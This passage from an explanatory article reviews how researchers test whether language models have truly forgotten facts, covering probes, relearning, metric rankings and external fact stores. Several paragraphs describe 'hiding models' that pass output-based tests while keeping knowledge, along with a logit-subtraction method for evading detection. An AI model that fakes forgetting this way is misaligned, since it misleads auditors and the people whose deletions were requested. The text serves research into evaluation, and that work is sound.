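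The disagreement is less clear than those figures make it look. On Qwen3, the AUCs for NPO are nearly the same on both tests, at 0.57 to 0.62 for the final-layer probe and 0.58 to 0.61 for relearning. With only 48 people, comparing two equally ignorant models could produce an AUC of about 0.4 to 0.6 by chance. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, and warns that the scale from 0 to 1 is unstable where the taught and never-taught models barely differ. The evidence is better for RMU, whose probe result was exactly 0.50 while its relearning result was higher than any hiding model's.

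### An answer that is too unlikely

Only the probability of the correct answer flagged every unlearned model, because it was far too low in each one. The never-taught GPT-2 model gave the correct city an average log probability of −9.0, or about 1 in 8,000. After NPO, the average was −33 in one run and −36 in the other, both less than 1 in 200 trillion. A model whose training data never mentioned a person should not give that person's true birthplace a probability so much lower than other cities.

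Part of this fall is general damage, because NPO also lowered the log probability of the correct cities for the control people by 10 to 17. The drop for the forgotten people was larger by 8 to 10 on GPT-2 and by 13 to 32 on Qwen3. A tester checking Ana Velde's birthplace would therefore also need to ask about some novelists the model had never encountered.

This test is easy to run because it needs only output probabilities and a never-taught model for comparison. But it detects that someone has lowered the answer's probability, which doesn't show that the model still holds the answer. Every model in the study that lacked the information had been trained without it, so the study can't show what the test would detect in a model that had truly lost a fact through unlearning.

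Kaleem writes that Yang and Yeung (2026) found the same gap, but their headline result is in the opposite direction. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, they tested models that seemed close to a never-taught model on the wordings used in training. On new paraphrases of the forgotten facts, the loss was 2.82 lower than the never-taught level, so the correct answers were more likely than they would be for a never-taught model, and the models still held some of the information. Their results for gradient ascent and NPO agree better with Kaleem's, because both methods often pushed the loss far above the never-taught level.

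They also showed how to defeat the signal. They used nine models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, each with several random seeds, for 45 cases in all. In each case they made a hiding model by subtracting 10 from the score of every token in the forgotten answers, just before the software turned scores into probabilities, and left the parameters unchanged. In 12 cases, this happened to put the answers close enough to the never-taught level to pass every test based on outputs. A developer who aimed for that level could presumably succeed more often. Yang and Yeung note that catching such a model requires further training or access to its parameters.

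A test can also be too strict. Yang and Yeung initially required a loss of at most 0.5 on the facts the model was meant to keep, along with other fixed limits, and only 3 of 820 unlearned models passed. They then applied the same limits to their reference models. The taught model met the limit for retained facts in just 4 of 45 cases, because its typical loss was 1.20, and the never-taught model met all the requirements in one case. The limits were too strict even for the reference models, and without that check the failures would have been blamed on the unlearning methods.

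Most developers can't afford to train a never-taught model, so Yang and Yeung tried replacing it with newly invented facts that no model had learned. A model fails if its loss on the forgotten facts has risen less than its loss on the new ones. The test worked well for nonsense facts, rejecting the taught model in all 45 cases and accepting the never-taught one in 44. On TOFU, however, it rejected every unlearned model. The never-taught model could already predict much of the forgotten text from its style, with a loss of about 0.5 to 2, while the new questions had a loss of about 8. Ana Velde's birthplace would cause similar trouble because it is easy to guess.

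All these models are small. Kaleem warns that the results may differ for larger models, for answers longer than one token and for facts a model picks up naturally. Kaleem also warns that a method could hide information in ways the hiding models don't represent. The invented facts were added recently, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove, so the tests may face harder cases in practice.

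### Which metrics do best

In 2025, Dorna and colleagues ran a larger check on 12 metrics for scoring unlearning. They trained 60 versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Thirty learned facts about 20 of TOFU's invented authors from the original questions and answers, paraphrases or biographies. The other 30 learned nothing true about those authors. The researchers trained some of these on the same questions with wrong answers, or on biographies of celebrities, so that a metric could not succeed just by measuring familiarity with the format.

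A metric's faithfulness is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random model with the knowledge than to one without it. Its robustness depends on what happens when someone changes an unlearned model that the metric has already passed. Dorna and colleagues drew on roughly 400 unlearned models and excluded any that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness. They compressed some models to four bits per parameter and calculated

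Q = min(1, score before compression ÷ score after)

A higher score means more knowledge. If compression raises a model's score from 0.2 to 0.4, Q is 0.5, because the metric had missed something that compression brought back. They also trained models for one pass through the forget set and calculated

R = min(1, rise in the never-taught model's score ÷ rise in the unlearned model's score)

If the unlearned model's score rises twice as much as the never-taught model's, R is 0.5. Robustness is the harmonic mean of Q and R, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness. The harmonic mean of two numbers a and b is 2ab/(a + b), so it is low if either number is low.

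| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression (Q) | Relearning (R) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (least likely tokens) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

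Extraction strength is the largest share of an answer, counted from the end, that a model can produce exactly when given the start. A model that needs the first four of ten tokens to produce the other six scores 0.6. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the true text before each one. Membership inference detected knowledge well in ordinary models, but its results on unlearned models often changed after compression. In slides for NeurIPS, Dorna and colleagues say that "no metric is truly faithful or robust".

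The two best metrics depend on exact wording, which is odd because a paraphrase easily escapes such measures. The result calls for caution, partly because the 30 models that had the knowledge were not trained to hide it. A high faithfulness score shows that a metric can separate models that openly know something from models that don't, but Kaleem's hiding models passed every test that relied on their answers. The robustness score helps only with hidden knowledge that compression or one round of training can bring back.

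The ranking also depends on the models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check of 13 metrics on models that handle both images and text. BLEU, which counts short phrases that two texts share, was the best overall, whereas the comparable word-overlap measure came only eighth out of 12 in the earlier study. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test behind TOFU's forget quality was the most faithful but did less well on robustness. A developer choosing a metric for a new kind of model would be wise to repeat the check instead of relying on either ranking.

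Models whose knowledge is known also provide a target score for forgetting. Dorna and colleagues combined four metrics into a forgetting score from 0 to 1, and a model never taught about the authors to be forgotten scored 0.31. Gradient difference scored 0.97, about three times as high, even though the never-taught model had nothing to forget. The problem showed up in a separate privacy score, where gradient difference got 0.003 and the never-taught model got 1.

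### Facts kept in an external store

Another way to know what a model's parameters hold is to keep facts out of them from the start of training. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, trained models to look facts up as they write. Software first marks the facts in the training text, such as "Tartu" in "Ana Velde was born in Tartu". The model learns to predict the surrounding words and to request a lookup where a fact belongs, but it is not trained to predict the fact. When the finished model requests a lookup, the software uses the model's hidden state to find the closest entry in a store and inserts that entry into the text. The store built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries.

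A developer makes the system forget a fact by deleting its entry from the store. The deletion is exact and changes no parameters. On TOFU, it gave a forget quality above 0.05 with no loss of general ability. The parameters might still hold the fact, but a tester can check by switching the store off. The table compares a 360-million-parameter version of the system with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same Wikipedia text.

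| Test | With the store | Store switched off | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about little-known subjects (PopQA) | 46.5 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| Difficult factual questions (SimpleQA) | 21.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Completing factual statements (T-REx) | 47.4 | 27.4 | 46.3 |

The large drop on PopQA is weak evidence of what the parameters hold, because the model without its store did almost as well as the ordinary model. Small models remember few obscure facts however they are trained. T-REx is more informative. Without its store, the model completed far fewer statements correctly than the ordinary one, so training had kept many facts out of the parameters. It still got 27.4% right, though some of those will be guesses.

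These are averages, but a person who asks for a deletion cares about one entry. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, July 2026) reports an audit of individual deletions from an earlier model of this type, with 382 million parameters. Raeesi and Roed asked the model about each fact with its entry in place, then with the entry and its known aliases deleted, and finally with lookups also switched off. A correct answer in the last condition must come from the parameters or from a guess. The audit covered 2,038 entries in 13 databases, with six wordings of each question, for 12,228 tests.

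With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of tests, or about 14 times. With lookups on, it did so in 0.7% of tests on the database released with the model, and in 13.6% on databases that Raeesi and Roed filled with near-duplicates. For example, deleting the entry that gives Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States leaves another that gives it as the seat of the country's government. An entry about the location of Ana Velde's childhood home could likewise keep a deleted answer about her available. The model may therefore be able to get an answer from its database even when its parameters don't contain it.

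The averages understate how much can survive. On three of the custom databases, the model answered almost nothing correctly even before any deletion, so those tests could hardly show a fact surviving. One of the three is in the group with near-duplicates. In that group, the model recovered about 35% of the deleted answers on the database about countries.

The 0.11% figure also comes from a test of answers. Raeesi and Roed did not use probes or further training, so they would have missed any fact that the parameters held but the model didn't output. Their audit accepted only the model's single most probable answer, and only if it matched exactly. With lookups off, a request to the store returns "unknown", and a model that has learned to rely on the store may repeat this instead of recalling the answer. Feldman and colleagues stopped their model from requesting lookups at all, which may be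 part of the reason they found more left in the parameters, although their models and questions were different too.
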